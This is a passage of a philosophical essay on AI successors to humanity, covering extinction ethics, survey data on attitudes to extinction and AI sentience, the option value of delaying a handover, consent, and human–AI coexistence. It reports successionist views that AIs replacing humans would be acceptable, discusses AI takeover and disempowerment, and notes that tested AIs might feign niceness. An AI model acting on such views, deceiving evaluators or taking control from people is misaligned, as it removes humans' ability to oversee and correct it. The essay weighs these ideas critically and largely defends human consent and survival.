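An heir usually inherits after a death he did nothing to cause, and many legal systems bar murderers from inheriting from their victims. In a 2024 article, Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça propose artificial successors for cases where the successors did not cause our extinction. They describe them as an insurance policy for humanity. If runaway climate change or an uncontrollable pandemic made extinction unavoidable, machines that preserved human traits could take our place. Lavazza and Vilaça consider extinction a tragedy, so they don't present replacement as an ideal.

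In a reply titled *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, the philosopher Alexandre Erler worries that the plan accepts extinction too quickly and that the effort might be better spent on preventing it. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10%, and successors would save half the value that extinction would otherwise destroy. Having them ready would then be worth as much as cutting the risk by five percentage points. If they would save only a tenth of the value, any measure that took the same effort and cut the risk by more than one percentage point would be better. Erler grants, however, that having no plan for the worst case might be irresponsible.

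The insurance may also fail in a disaster that AI itself causes. A rogue superintelligence would probably want the computing power the successors needed, and a friendly AI strong enough to protect the successors could presumably have protected humans too. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that the rogue system might itself be a reasonably satisfactory successor, but Erler sees little reason to expect admirable qualities in something people designed purely as a tool.

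Erler also questions what kind of successor would be worth having. Lavazza and Vilaça seem to allow for machines that share our memories, beliefs and desires, and so are psychologically continuous with us, but are not conscious. Erler thinks this idea is coherent but doubts that such an existence would have much value. He suggests that few people would want many extra years as a sleepwalker, even one who wrote an ambitious novel, if nobody would ever consciously read it. He finds the case for conscious successors much stronger. If they were also psychologically continuous with living people, those people could survive the disappearance of humanity.

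The proposal is easier to accept than Shiller's because these successors would displace nobody. Even Cohen's bias towards existing things gives no reason to refuse them, since humanity would be lost either way. But accepting successors after an unavoidable extinction doesn't commit us to accepting successors who cause one.

In practice, somebody would have to judge when extinction had become unavoidable. A government with successors waiting might give up too early, or do less to rescue the last few thousand survivors. It would be safer to let the survivors decide when to activate the successors, and to design the successors to help any humans who turned up later.

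### What we owe to past generations

Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that even if everybody alive freely agreed to let humanity end, this would wrong our forebears who gave up life, limb and livelihood for posterity, because it would make their sacrifices less worthwhile.

*Do We Owe the Past a Future* (Kaczmarek and Beard, 2022) describes the Unfinished Business Account. Suppose someone makes a great sacrifice that goes beyond her duty, and reasonably judges that it will allow somebody else to achieve a greater good. On this account, the beneficiary wrongs her if he then fails to promote that good. For example, if a librarian died carrying manuscripts out of a fire so that later generations could read them, people who threw the manuscripts away would wrong her even though she was dead.

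In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021), Finneron-Burns objects that it is unclear what counts as realising the benefits of a sacrifice. If scholars have already read the manuscripts for three centuries, perhaps the librarian's sacrifice has achieved enough. She also objects that Kaczmarek and Beard have not shown that existence can benefit people, which their argument assumes.

If we do have such debts, artificial successors could discharge some of them. The librarian wanted people to read the manuscripts, and artificial readers who loved the manuscripts would make her death as worthwhile as human readers would. But if a man ruined his health in a mine so that his family would prosper for generations, a thriving society of machines would not be what he worked for. Many who made sacrifices for posterity probably fall somewhere in between. They pictured human descendants but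 never had to consider any other kind, so it is hard to say whether artificial ones would have disappointed them.

This uncertainty is a reason for living humans not to end humanity by choice, since most of those people expected human heirs. If extinction were unavoidable, the last humans would not betray anyone by leaving the manuscripts to machines that wanted to read them.

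## Where the intuition comes from and what it is evidence for

Many people who have followed the arguments for artificial heirs still feel that a world without humans would lack something. If this feeling persists after careful thought, a defender of human survival can treat it as evidence that humanity has a value of its own. A critic can answer that people would have the feeling whether or not humanity had such value. To decide between them, it helps to know what people feel, what they feel it about, and why.

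### How bad people think extinction is

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of Parfit's comparison to 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 Oxford students. They replaced his nuclear war with an unnamed catastrophe, and his 99% death toll with 80%, so that recovery would seem plausible. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

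Most participants disagreed with Parfit, but their answers changed a lot when the researchers changed the story. The table shows the share of participants in each version who agreed with him that the last step was the greater one. The students saw only two of the versions.

| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of people | 23% | 19% | 37% |
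| It kills 80% or 100% of zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| It makes 80% or 100% of people sterile | 47% | 29% | – |
| It kills people, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – |
| It kills people, but survivors' descendants would have a very long and very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Schubert and colleagues think people focus on the victims, and 80% of humanity is already so many that the remaining 20% seem to add comparatively little. The sterilisation version tests this because nobody dies. In Britain, the share who agreed with Parfit doubled, which suggests that the killing had distracted people from the end of humanity. The American result is weaker. If sterilisation made no real difference, a gap that large would still turn up by chance about 6% of the time, just over the usual 5% limit.

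However, sterilising people still harms them, as in the alien story, so anyone who counts the harm to more than six billion people will still think the first 80% matters most. A version in which everyone freely decided not to have children would more cleanly separate extinction from harm.

British participants were almost twice as likely to say that the last 20% mattered most when the victims were zebras as when they were humans. Presumably nobody was thinking of lost future discoveries in the zebra version, so many people seem to value a species apart from its individual members. When the victims are human, horror at the deaths may hide a similar concern for our own species.

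These results don't show what people think about replacement, because in every version with human victims, nobody replaces humanity after extinction. Participants who agreed with Parfit may have cared about losing happiness, knowledge or culture, and successors could supply all three. The largest change in participants' answers came from describing a future without war, crime or sadness, and from telling them that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Researchers could add an outcome in which everybody becomes infertile and conscious machines go on to build the same happy world. If people thought this was almost as good as a human recovery, they must care mainly about what the future contains.

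Agreeing with Parfit isn't a sign of attachment to *Homo sapiens* either. Of the 28 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause, 24 agreed with him without prompting, but many writers on existential risk use "humanity" in the broad sense.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 185 Americans and 143 people in China whether it would be good, bad or neither if humans went extinct in the next hundred years. About 69% of the Americans and 70% of the people in China said it would be bad. Fewer than one in ten in either country said it would be good, and between a fifth and a quarter said neither. On average, people considered both painful and painless extinction bad, but they thought a painful one worse.

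Their reasons are more informative than the totals. The reasons they endorsed most strongly were that extinction would destroy all human progress, that we would fail in our duty to protect future generations, and that the people who died would be hurt. Successors could carry on the progress, and a peaceful replacement would hurt hardly anyone. The duty to future generations might cover only humans, or it might cover whoever comes next, and most people have probably never had to decide which they meant.

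### Surveys about artificial minds

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to ask people directly whether they would accept conscious AI successors who lived good lives. The closest ones ask about fears, rights or regulation.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults. Its *FLI Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) lists "replacement" and "extinction" among the top reasons respondents gave against developing advanced AI, but those who chose "replacement" may have been thinking of their jobs. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, but someone can fear being killed by machines without objecting to humans leaving them the planet in a thousand years.

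Questions about sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel pleasure or pain, are a little more relevant. According to Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024), 69% of Americans in 2023 supported a ban on sentient AI, while 38% supported legal rights for it. Supporters of the ban might want to keep humans in charge or to spare machines from suffering. Public First, a polling company, found that most people would refuse human-level rights even to an AI that was as clever as a human or felt emotions as humans do. This suggests a preference for humans that doesn't depend on doubts about the machine's feelings, though someone could deny an AI the vote without thinking its life worthless.

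Public arguments between experts don't fill the gap. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the premises behind guests' opinions about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk differed mainly over forecasts and what causes what. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy disagree about how quickly dangerous capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from failures, but both treat human extinction as unacceptable. When both sides start from that premise, their argument doesn't show how either would defend it against somebody who welcomed successors.

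### Whether people accept the assumptions

Even if a survey did ask about flourishing successors, participants might not believe that the successors had feelings. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (Caviola, 2025) describes a study by Caviola and Ladak in which participants imagined a video call in the year 2200 with a new colleague called Emma, who was warm, friendly and indistinguishable from a human. The researchers then told them that Emma was an AI and that experts unanimously agreed she had real feelings. Even so, 70% of participants attributed more sentience to an ant than to Emma.

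Very little changed participants' minds. When they imagined knowing Emma for a whole year, they still rated her below the ant. Her rating rose only to about the ant's level when she was an exact digital replica of a human being, including the brain, or had a perfectly lifelike body. In the same research, 44% of people said that AI could never have feelings, 31% were unsure and 25% thought it possible. *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, which reports five experiments of this kind with 3,455 participants, found the largest increase when the AI had gradually developed out of a human being and kept that person's memories. Many people gave advanced systems very low scores, while others gave them very high ones.

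Someone who thinks Emma feels nothing will presumably think the same of ten billion Emmas. If that person says a galaxy of happy machines would be worthless, they may be judging a galaxy of unconscious ones, which everyone in this debate already rejects. This assumption matters a great deal because people connect moral status with feeling. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), 44% of the American public said that having emotions contributes a great deal to deserving moral consideration, compared with 25% for intelligence.

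Philosophers may have the same difficulty. They can easily write "suppose they are conscious" and still picture rows of humming cabinets. They can also lose track of the assumption that the machines are kind, since in most stories about machines outliving us, the machines kill us. A reader who has seen a dozen such films may feel uneasy about gentle successors without noticing that she expects them to turn hostile.

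We can check this by imagining successors whose consciousness nobody doubts. Suppose humans die out peacefully because they have too few children, and ten million years later the descendants of raccoons tell stories, build hospitals and put on plays. They are warm-blooded, they cry when hurt, and they did us no harm. Someone whose unease disappears in this case was probably worried about whether machines can feel, but if they are still sad that no humans are left, their feeling is about humans.

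Many people will probably still doubt that machines are conscious after the first digital minds exist. Experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) gave a median forecast that only 60% of citizens would believe in digital minds ten years after the first one was created. Such doubts might be a good reason for caution about real machines, but they are not evidence that humanity has a value that conscious successors would lack, because they are about whether the successors would be conscious at all.

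### The preference for humans over animals

Psychologists know more about how people compare humans with animals. Caviola's *The Psychology of Speciesism* summarises studies in which participants chose between helping a chimpanzee and helping a human with a severe mental disability. They were much more willing to help the human, even if they believed the chimpanzee was more intelligent and more capable of suffering. Beliefs about these capacities explained only a small part of whom people helped. This is evidence against the claim, sometimes made by critics of the word "speciesism", that people favour humans only because humans are more intelligent or can suffer more.

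This result resembles a choice between humans and better-off successors, because participants favoured the human even though they believed the other being had more of what supposedly matters. But it doesn't prove that they valued species as such. Kagan's modal personism would also explain their choice, and they may have been thinking of the disabled person's parents. Neither explanation counts against successors who have families of their own.

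Caviola also found that people who scored higher on a scale of speciesism tended to score higher on racism, sexism and homophobia. He calls the research purely descriptive, though he thinks the connection might make us question speciesism. But the scale measures attitudes towards animals, which are often about whether the strong may use the weak. Someone who opposes factory farming and gives money to refugees may still hope that humans will exist in a million years.

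The preference seems to grow stronger with age. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (2021), Matti Wilks and colleagues asked children aged five to nine and adults to choose between saving humans and saving dogs or pigs, in varying numbers. Many of the children valued a dog's life as much as a human's, and most would save ten pigs over one human. Almost all the adults would save one human over a hundred dogs or a hundred pigs. The researchers concluded that people probably learn from their society that humans matter far more than animals. The children might instead have chosen as they did because they know too little about what a human death involves, but the result still makes it harder to regard the adult preference as a simple instinct.

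### The evolutionary argument against the intuition

A critic may say that evolution explains the wish for human survival so well that we needn't suppose the wish is correct. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, because it tries to discredit a belief by showing where the belief came from:

1. The intuition that humans should survive comes from natural selection for loyalty to one's own group.
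2. Selection favoured this loyalty because it helped our ancestors to leave descendants, whether or not it was morally right.
3. An intuition is weak evidence if it comes from a process that does not track moral truth.
4. So the intuition is weak evidence that a future without humans would be worse.

The premise about group loyalty is weaker than it looks. Our ancestors competed mostly with other humans, so loyalty to the whole species would have made someone a poor ally against a rival group. Selection could explain why people care about their children and a few dozen companions, but it has no obvious way to produce concern for eight billion strangers or for people who will live in the year 5000. That concern seems more like something people developed from older loyalties with the help of religion, history and maps of the world. A critic could replace evolution with culture in the argument,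 but would then have to show that this culturally learned concern is mistaken, since some moral beliefs that people learn from their culture, such as the belief that slavery is wrong, are presumably true.

The argument may also prove too much, because concern for welfare has an evolutionary history as well. Animals that minded pain avoided injury, and parents who were distressed by a baby's crying had more babies who survived. If such a history discredits a belief, it also discredits the belief that suffering is bad, and the impartial case for successors fails along with the case for humans.

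Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued in 2012 that natural selection can explain why we care about ourselves, our relatives and our allies, but not why anyone should think that a stranger's good matters as much as her own. People who help strangers to their own detriment tend to leave fewer descendants. They therefore thought that evolution discredits partiality but not Sidgwick's impartial principle, since people must have reached that principle by reasoning.

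Guy Kahane replied in 2014 that this makes the argument self-defeating. Under the impartial principle, we count equal goods equally, but the principle doesn't specify what is good. To reach any conclusion about successors, we also need the conviction that happiness is good and suffering is bad, and evolution can explain that conviction at least as easily as it explains loyalty. If we can defend the conviction in some other way, defenders of partiality can look for another way to defend theirs.

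The belief that pain is bad probably has a better defence than loyalty to the species does. A man with a toothache can tell that his pain is bad from how it feels, without relying on an instinct or a theory. Nobody can tell in that way that a world of thriving raccoons would be missing something. But the toothache supports only the claim that welfare matters. The impartial argument needs the stronger claim that nothing but welfare matters, or something close to it, to conclude that humanity adds no value of its own.

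A successful debunking argument would remove the intuition as evidence that a good future requires human survival, but it would not show that the claim is false. If a thermometer is stuck at 20 degrees, its reading is no reason to believe the room is at 20 degrees, but the room may still be at that temperature. Likewise, showing that the intuition comes from status quo bias, which the reversal test tries to detect, would not show that the intuition is false. A defender of human survival could still appeal to Frick's and Cohen's accounts of final value, but she would have to defend them without saying that they match what most people feel.

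### The argument against successionism's appeal

The same kind of argument works in the other direction. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses why the belief that AI should replace humanity might spread, whether or not it is true. It treats beliefs as competing for people's minds, and suggests that a belief can win by relieving distress.

According to the post, the development of AI causes several kinds of distress. Most people who build advanced AI have heard that it could be catastrophic, yet they want to think of themselves as good. They may also grieve over becoming obsolete, dread a future without value, and fear being on the losing side of history. Many grew up believing that new technology usually makes life better, which is hard to reconcile with technology that might kill everyone. Successionism relieves all of this distress by treating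 the machines as our worthy children and their rise as inevitable, which makes the engineer who builds them a hero and the end of humanity a happy ending.

This story is plausible, and the post illustrates it with quotations from well-known AI enthusiasts, but it offers no measurements. Its author expects the pressure to be strongest among people closest to the work, which researchers could test by asking AI developers and other engineers the same questions every year. The results would still be hard to interpret, because people who work on AI have also spent more time thinking about what machines might become.

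The author believes that successionism is false and dangerous, but says the post is about why such ideas spread, not whether they are true. The author is right to separate these questions, because explaining why an idea spreads proves little by itself about whether it is true. If an engineer feels relief at the thought of worthy successors, she may have reason to recheck the arguments that persuaded her, but her relief doesn't make them wrong. When she does, she will find premises that did not come from distress at AI companies, including some from Sidgwick, who died in 1900.

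The explanation also isn't very specific. The post mentions other thoughts that would calm the same engineer, such as that the risk is small or that it is better for responsible people to build AI first, and it calls successionism a less common result. So distress might explain why she wants a comforting belief but not why she chose this one.

One commenter objected that somebody could write much the same post about AI safety, since people who warn of disaster also get to be heroes and have a community that rewards them for agreeing. The author replied that he had somewhat similar concerns about beliefs in doom. Scheffler's work on the afterlife suggests that many people find their own deaths easier to bear if they expect humanity to go on, so a critic could also say that people who want humanity to survive believe in its special value because it comforts them. Since critics can explain either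 side's beliefs by what people gain from holding them, these explanations roughly cancel out, and we have to go back to the arguments.

### Wanting humanity to continue without a principle

All these debunking arguments attack beliefs about what is good, so they have much less force against somebody who simply wants humans to survive. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett took this position in his 1978 essay "On Maximizing Happiness". He rejected the idea of a duty to bring happy people into existence. Yet he strongly wanted humanity to continue, provided this did not require too great a sacrifice, because he thought the human adventure had a marvellous past and hated the thought that it might have no future. He offered this as a personal preference and did not claim that any moral principle supported it.

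If a psychologist told Bennett that he wanted humanity to continue only because of evolution or his schooling, he could agree and go on wanting it. A man who learns that he loves the sea because he grew up beside it has no reason to stop loving it. Bennett would have a problem only if the wish conflicted with something he cared about more, such as if humanity could continue only by making its members miserable. His condition about what may be sacrificed for humanity to continue already allows for that.

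A wish need not be trivial just because no principle supports it. Suppose someone offers Bennett a pill that would make him content for humanity to end. He would have good reason to refuse, because he wants humanity to go on and the pill would do nothing to help it. His wish is therefore unlike a taste for coffee, which he could trade for a taste for tea and lose nothing. A mother whose son is in danger would also refuse a pill that stopped her from worrying about him, and she needs no moral theory to explain why.

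Bennett's wish leaves open whether nonhuman successors could fulfil it. Someone who loves the human adventure might be delighted to see conscious machines explore the galaxy with our maps and argue about our books, or might feel that our story had ended and another had begun. Bennett never claimed to have a principle that would decide this, so he would have to imagine the successors in some detail and see whether he still minded human extinction.

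## Conditions for a handover, and whether humans and successors could share the future

People deciding on a real handover cannot simply assume that the successors are conscious and happy. The machines would talk about their joys and sorrows, experts would disagree about whether to believe them, and nobody could reverse the decision. Uncertainty about an irreversible choice gives even an impartial person a reason to keep humans alive, though the reason has limits.

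### What waiting is worth

In the earlier example, a generation of humans had 600 billion units of welfare and a generation of successors had 1,600 billion. Suppose either future would last a hundred generations, and there is a 20% chance that the successors feel nothing, which would make their future worthless. If humans had to choose now or never, someone who counts total welfare should still hand over, because the successors' expected welfare is 80% of 1,600 billion, or 1,280 billion per generation, more than twice what the humans would have. Some doubt about whether the successors are conscious is therefore not enough reason for her to keep the humans. She would have to think it more than 62.5% likely that the successors feel nothing.

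The answer changes if humans can wait. Suppose one more generation of research would settle whether the successors are conscious. The table gives total welfare over the hundred generations, in billions of units.

| Choice | Successors conscious (80%) | Successors not conscious (20%) | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over now | 160,000 | 0 | 128,000 |
| Wait one generation, then hand over only if they are conscious | 159,000 | 60,000 | 139,200 |
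| Never hand over | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

Waiting loses 1,000 billion units if the successors are conscious and saves 60,000 billion if they are not. At these odds, even a delay of fourteen generations would be worthwhile. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open until one knows more. Waiting has this benefit because humans can still hand over later, while unconscious machines are unlikely to bring humans back.

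Successors might also be conscious and have terrible values. If the 20% chance were of a population living in misery, at −80 each, handing over now would be worth only 96,000 billion units, while the value of waiting would be unchanged. The case for waiting also grows stronger the longer the future is expected to last, because a delay takes up a smaller share of it. If there is only a 1% chance that the successors feel nothing, waiting a generation is a mistake when the future lasts a hundred generations but worthwhile when it lasts more than 165.

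People disagree about how much doubt is reasonable. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that much of the pessimism about AIs with their own goals comes from picturing them all as paperclip maximisers. Barnett, in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, argues that physicalist theories of consciousness should lead us to expect conscious AIs, and that AIs trained on human writing will probably share most of our moral concepts. The second argument is weaker than the first, because it's possible to understand a moral concept without acting on it, as a con artist understands honesty.

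### When waiting is a mistake

The case for waiting fails if research would teach us nothing. Some people doubt that anyone could ever tell whether a machine is conscious. If they are right, a generation of research would leave the odds at 20%, and the delay would reduce expected welfare by 680 billion units.

It also fails if waiting is dangerous. Suppose humans might destroy themselves while they wait and leave no successors, an outcome that an immediate handover would have avoided. In the example, waiting is the worse choice once the chance of such a disaster exceeds about 8%. But the disaster would have to be one that successors could survive and humans could not, and a war that wrecked every power station might destroy both.

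Competition is a more immediate problem. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano, an AI safety researcher, said that if everyone's property were perfectly secure, a cautious person could stay on her own land and develop AI slowly. But most resources are still unclaimed, and whoever develops technology faster will get more of them. He guessed that the problem might still be a third as large without competition, since most people want nicer things next year. A company that waits alone may therefore change only who builds the successors. If its rivals are careless, their successors could be worse than the ones it would have built, so waiting works best when rivals have agreed to wait too.

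Delay can also hurt people alive now, such as a patient who dies a year before an AI discovers a cure for their disease. That is a reason to develop medical AI quickly, but not to hand over control of the planet, since an AI can cure diseases without that control.

### Three conditions for an acceptable successor

In a 2018 post called "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?", Christiano asked which AIs would make good successors even if we had failed to give them our goals. According to *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, an essay partly drafted with language models, he distinguishes an AI that we can wrong from an AI whose success would be good. A sadistic machine might be able to suffer, so it would be wrong to torture it, but it would also be wrong to give it a galaxy. He also warns against using AIs' apparent similarity to our children as a reason to welcome them.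 Comparing them to corporations would be just as accurate, he writes, and neither comparison is close to the truth.

He illustrates a good successor with a thought experiment. We simulate evolution on a computer until it produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours. We then test whether its members are "nice", including whether they would hand over control to a cooperative civilisation they had simulated themselves. If they pass, we give them control of our world. The test applies the golden rule, since we might be somebody else's simulation and would want our simulators to be generous.

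The proposal has serious difficulties. The simulated people might guess that someone was watching and pretend to be nice. Simulating their whole history could also mean creating every plague and massacre in it, with real victims if the simulated people can suffer. Christiano treats such a handover as a Plan B. Even if we knew how to build an AI that would probably be a good successor, he would still prefer one that does what humans want, because an obedient AI leaves every option open while people think.

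Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, is much keener on succession. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium in New York on the "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. According to Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Faggella told the audience that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe, that humanity carries it like a torch, and that AI might carry it further and create forms of value beyond our imagination. His talk implies that a worthy successor must have experiences and be able to spread and enrich them. He doesn't welcome every kind of successor, and his recorded conversation with Wright (2026), in *AI After Us*, has a segment on succession scenarios to avoid.

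In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Alexander's condition for a handover is that the successors do not replace us by force. He adds that the AIs he would be comfortable with won't appear by default, and that making a successor we can be proud of takes the same work as making one we could trust with humanity's fate.

A successor could meet some of these conditions and fail others. A conscious conqueror that filled the galaxy with bliss would have both of Faggella's traits but fail Alexander's condition about force. Unconscious machines that kept every promise would satisfy Alexander's condition and might pass Christiano's test of cooperation, but Faggella would reject them. Happy machines that never attacked anyone but refused to share control with any later civilisation would fail only Christiano's test. A cautious person could insist on all of these conditions, since each guards against a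 different mistake.

### The argument over the symposium

People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that influence American AI policy attended the symposium. Their attendance shows that some insiders take succession seriously, but not how many do or whether those who attended support it. One guest, a researcher at a major AI company, told Samuel that it would be all right if no humans survived, because AIs had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. This is a weak form of survival, since libraries also preserve human writing and few people would be consoled if only libraries were left.

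Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, dissented. He wanted AI to remain a tool that helps humans flourish. Faggella replied that most people in the room disagreed. Carson's proposal would avoid replacement, but if the AIs are conscious, treating them as tools looks like slavery.

Samuel objects that successionists speak as if value came from a cosmic vantage point, when it is "always value to someone", and humans are valuable to humans. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks more intelligence is good from the universe's point of view. It works less well against someone who cares about the successors for their own sake, because a conscious successor's life would be valuable to that successor. Until successors exist, however, only humans' concerns can guide the choice. Samuel's principle therefore supports giving living humans a say more clearly than it supports ranking their future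 above the successors'.

Samuel also thinks that ordinary humanism is too static to answer the successionists. In his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo urges people to "remain profoundly human", which she takes to mean using technology to cure diseases but not to augment the species. She points out that *Homo sapiens* has always been changing, and that even farming changed the shape of our jaws. She wants a new humanism that offers people a view of what they should become, so that they can decide which changes to accept and which to refuse.

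The demand is reasonable, but it makes the boundary of humanity harder to defend. If people may add new senses and rewrite their genes, their descendants might eventually differ from us as much as some machines would. A new humanist could answer that it matters how the change happens. A woman who chooses a removable implant is still directing her own life, but she no longer is if a company decides that humans are obsolete.

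### Whose consent would count

Shiller says his argument doesn't justify bringing about replacement against the wishes of existing people. But eight billion people don't all want the same thing. Suppose 60% vote for replacement and 40%, or 3.2 billion people, vote against it. A majority may raise taxes or build a railway, but it may not forbid the minority to have children. So, as with the persuasive aliens, to end humanity by consent, nearly everybody would have to agree, and keep agreeing for as long as anyone could still have a child.

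Building a conscious machine should not require everyone's consent, because one person could then veto the project for the whole world. But a machine that might take over the planet is a public matter, like a dam above a town. The people who live below the dam should have a say through their government, even though no single resident has a veto. Public institutions should therefore decide whether to risk building successors, although the decision to have children should be left to each person.

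Samuel reports that several wealthy supporters of successionism want to escape democratic control through space colonies or cities run by corporations. That makes it more likely that a few people would begin a handover nobody else had agreed to, though it doesn't show that a future of successors would be bad.

A ban on force might not be enough to protect people who want humanity to continue. Suppose the successors threaten nobody but outbid humans for land, energy and food until hardly any couple can afford a child. Humanity would then die out against its wishes, even though every sale was voluntary. A useful condition would therefore guarantee these people the means to carry on.

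Once conscious AIs exist, their wishes count too. Yudkowsky once proposed that a very powerful AI should do what existing humans would want if they knew more and thought better, as far as they would agree with each other. Carlsmith asks why only humans should have a say if intelligent, morally important AIs already live among us. Excluding them for not being human would be speciesism. Excluding them because their values would make the future worse by our standards would set a dangerous precedent, because the people in charge could use the same reason to exclude most humans, and perhaps everyone but themselves.

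Giving every AI a vote would not be safe for humans, because a program that can copy itself a billion times overnight could win any election. Humans and AIs would need rights that no majority could take away, or a rule that stops copying from creating extra votes.

### May one generation decide for the rest?

Even if everyone alive agreed to end humanity, they would be deciding for all the people who might have followed. On a narrow person-affecting view, those people have no complaint, because they never exist. But it still matters that ending humanity is irreversible, while continuing leaves the next generation free to stop.

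This makes it reasonable to demand more agreement for ending humanity than for continuing it, much as many countries require more than a bare majority to change the constitution. But if the choice always stays open, some generation may eventually choose to end humanity. If each generation had a 1% chance of doing so, humanity would have only about a 37% chance of lasting a hundred generations. People who want humanity to last may therefore have to persuade later generations to continue it, as well as leave them free to decide.

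Forethought published an argument for handing important decisions to philosophically reflective AIs, on the grounds that they are more likely than humans to get moral questions right. One objection is that this would disenfranchise humans. The author replies that far more beings would otherwise be disenfranchised, counting everyone we should expect to exist. This reply has some force if vast numbers of conscious AIs will exist anyway and have to live under human decisions. It is much weaker if humans can choose not to create them, since beings who never exist can't be disenfranchised. And even if AIs are wiser than humans, it doesn't follow that they should rule. A doctor may know better than her patient whether an operation is wise, but she still needs his consent.

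### Room for both

Consent would be a far less pressing issue if nobody had to make way for successors. Shiller himself allows for small human communities, although he thinks a species' value would require only token numbers. In M, the mixed future, a hundred million humans live beside 19.8 billion successors, and total welfare is only 0.6% lower than in S. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* considers a division that would give humans much more while giving up a far smaller share of the total. It would set aside a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, where humans and animals could thrive, and use almost all the rest of the accessible universe, a hundred billion galaxies, to produce pleasure.

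A strict maximiser will reply that losing a small share of a vast future is still a great loss, just as a famine is serious even if most of the world has enough to eat. M has 10 billion fewer units of welfare than S in every generation, as much as 125 million successors would enjoy. Reserving the whole Milky Way for humans would be a far greater concession. If the galaxy has 250 million habitable planets and each could support as many successors as S, this would exclude five billion billion successors at any one time.

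Her arithmetic is correct, but her comparison with famine holds only if failing to create a happy person is as bad as letting someone starve. Anyone who gives less weight to people who never exist will consider 0.6% a small sacrifice for the survival of humanity.

The maximiser also has her own reason to keep the humans in M, as insurance against the successors feeling nothing. If, as before, there is a 20% chance of this, and the humans could find it out within a generation and repopulate the planet, M has an expected welfare of about 139,100 billion units over a hundred generations, compared with 128,000 billion for handing everything over at once. M does almost exactly as well as waiting a generation, without making the successors wait. On these assumptions, the maximiser should keep a hundred million humans whenever she thinks there is more than about a 1.7% chance that the successors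 are not conscious.

Keeping a hundred million humans as insurance against successors that turn out to feel nothing would work only if those humans could take the planet back from machines that ran nearly all of it. They could not do that unless the designers had built the successors to step aside or had left the humans some way to make them.

If humans merged with the machines, the two might not have to divide the future between them. A biologist at Faggella's symposium hoped for this, though he expected only a select group to make the transition. Alexander is doubtful. He observes that surgeons could already implant swords and guns in people's arms, but nobody wants them to. A real merger with AI would mean rewiring so much of the brain that it would be unclear whose brain it was. In chess, teams of grandmasters and computers beat computers alone for about ten years, but now the human adds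 nothing. Merged humans might likewise fail to keep up with AIs, which would matter if they had to compete for everything they need, but not if they had a secure place of their own.

### Living beside stronger neighbours

Humans in M would no longer be in charge of history. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can control the things they care about without controlling the AIs around them. A human community could run its own farms, schools and hospitals while the successors settled other galaxies. The paper also describes Bales's distinction between three ways AI can disempower humans: it can dominate them, leave them unable to get what they want, or take over the main role in determining humanity's future. The humans in M would be disempowered in the third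 way but might avoid the first two. Icelanders are in a similar position now, since they govern themselves but have very little influence on the rest of the world.

Some people would find that future humiliating, especially if they had hoped that humans would lead the exploration of space. But humans would survive, and Icelanders seem to manage with little influence over world affairs.

The stronger side would have a moral reason to accept such an arrangement if Carlsmith is right that decent agents give weight to what others want. He thinks that a good person who woke up in a peaceful civilisation that only made paperclips, where nobody suffered, should mostly leave it alone, even if she could conquer it and fill it with joy. Successors who applied this principle would leave humans their land, however inefficiently humans used it, and humans would owe the successors the same respect.

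The principle doesn't settle who should get resources that nobody owns yet. If Carlsmith's law-abiding paperclip lovers turned most of the future's resources into paperclips, he would regard it as a catastrophic waste, even if everybody else had plenty of secure space. But he thinks competing with them for distant galaxies would not justify the same violence as fighting off an invader, because the galaxies don't belong to us either. If the successors filled those galaxies with worthwhile lives, the galaxies would not be wasted, and humans would have much less reason to compete for them.

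Boundaries can't protect everything that happens behind them. Liberal societies stop parents from torturing their children at home, and Carlsmith thinks we will have to protect digital minds on people's own computers in a similar way. The successors might therefore insist on inspecting the human reserve, and humans might want to inspect the successors' territory for the same reason. An agreement would have to specify who could enter, what they could look for, and what would happen if they found it.

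Even a good agreement would need enforcement. Carlsmith suggests that in a world of very powerful AIs, only ethics and hard power could make a boundary hold. Successors with good values might respect the reserve for centuries and then lose their position to less scrupulous rivals. One participant in an online discussion of a later Carlsmith talk, about whether good values can survive competition, thought it perhaps 80% likely that defence will be easier than attack in space. If so, a small human territory might be fairly safe even from stronger neighbours. But nobody has experience of such a conflict, and humans on a single planet would be an easy target if the guess were wrong.

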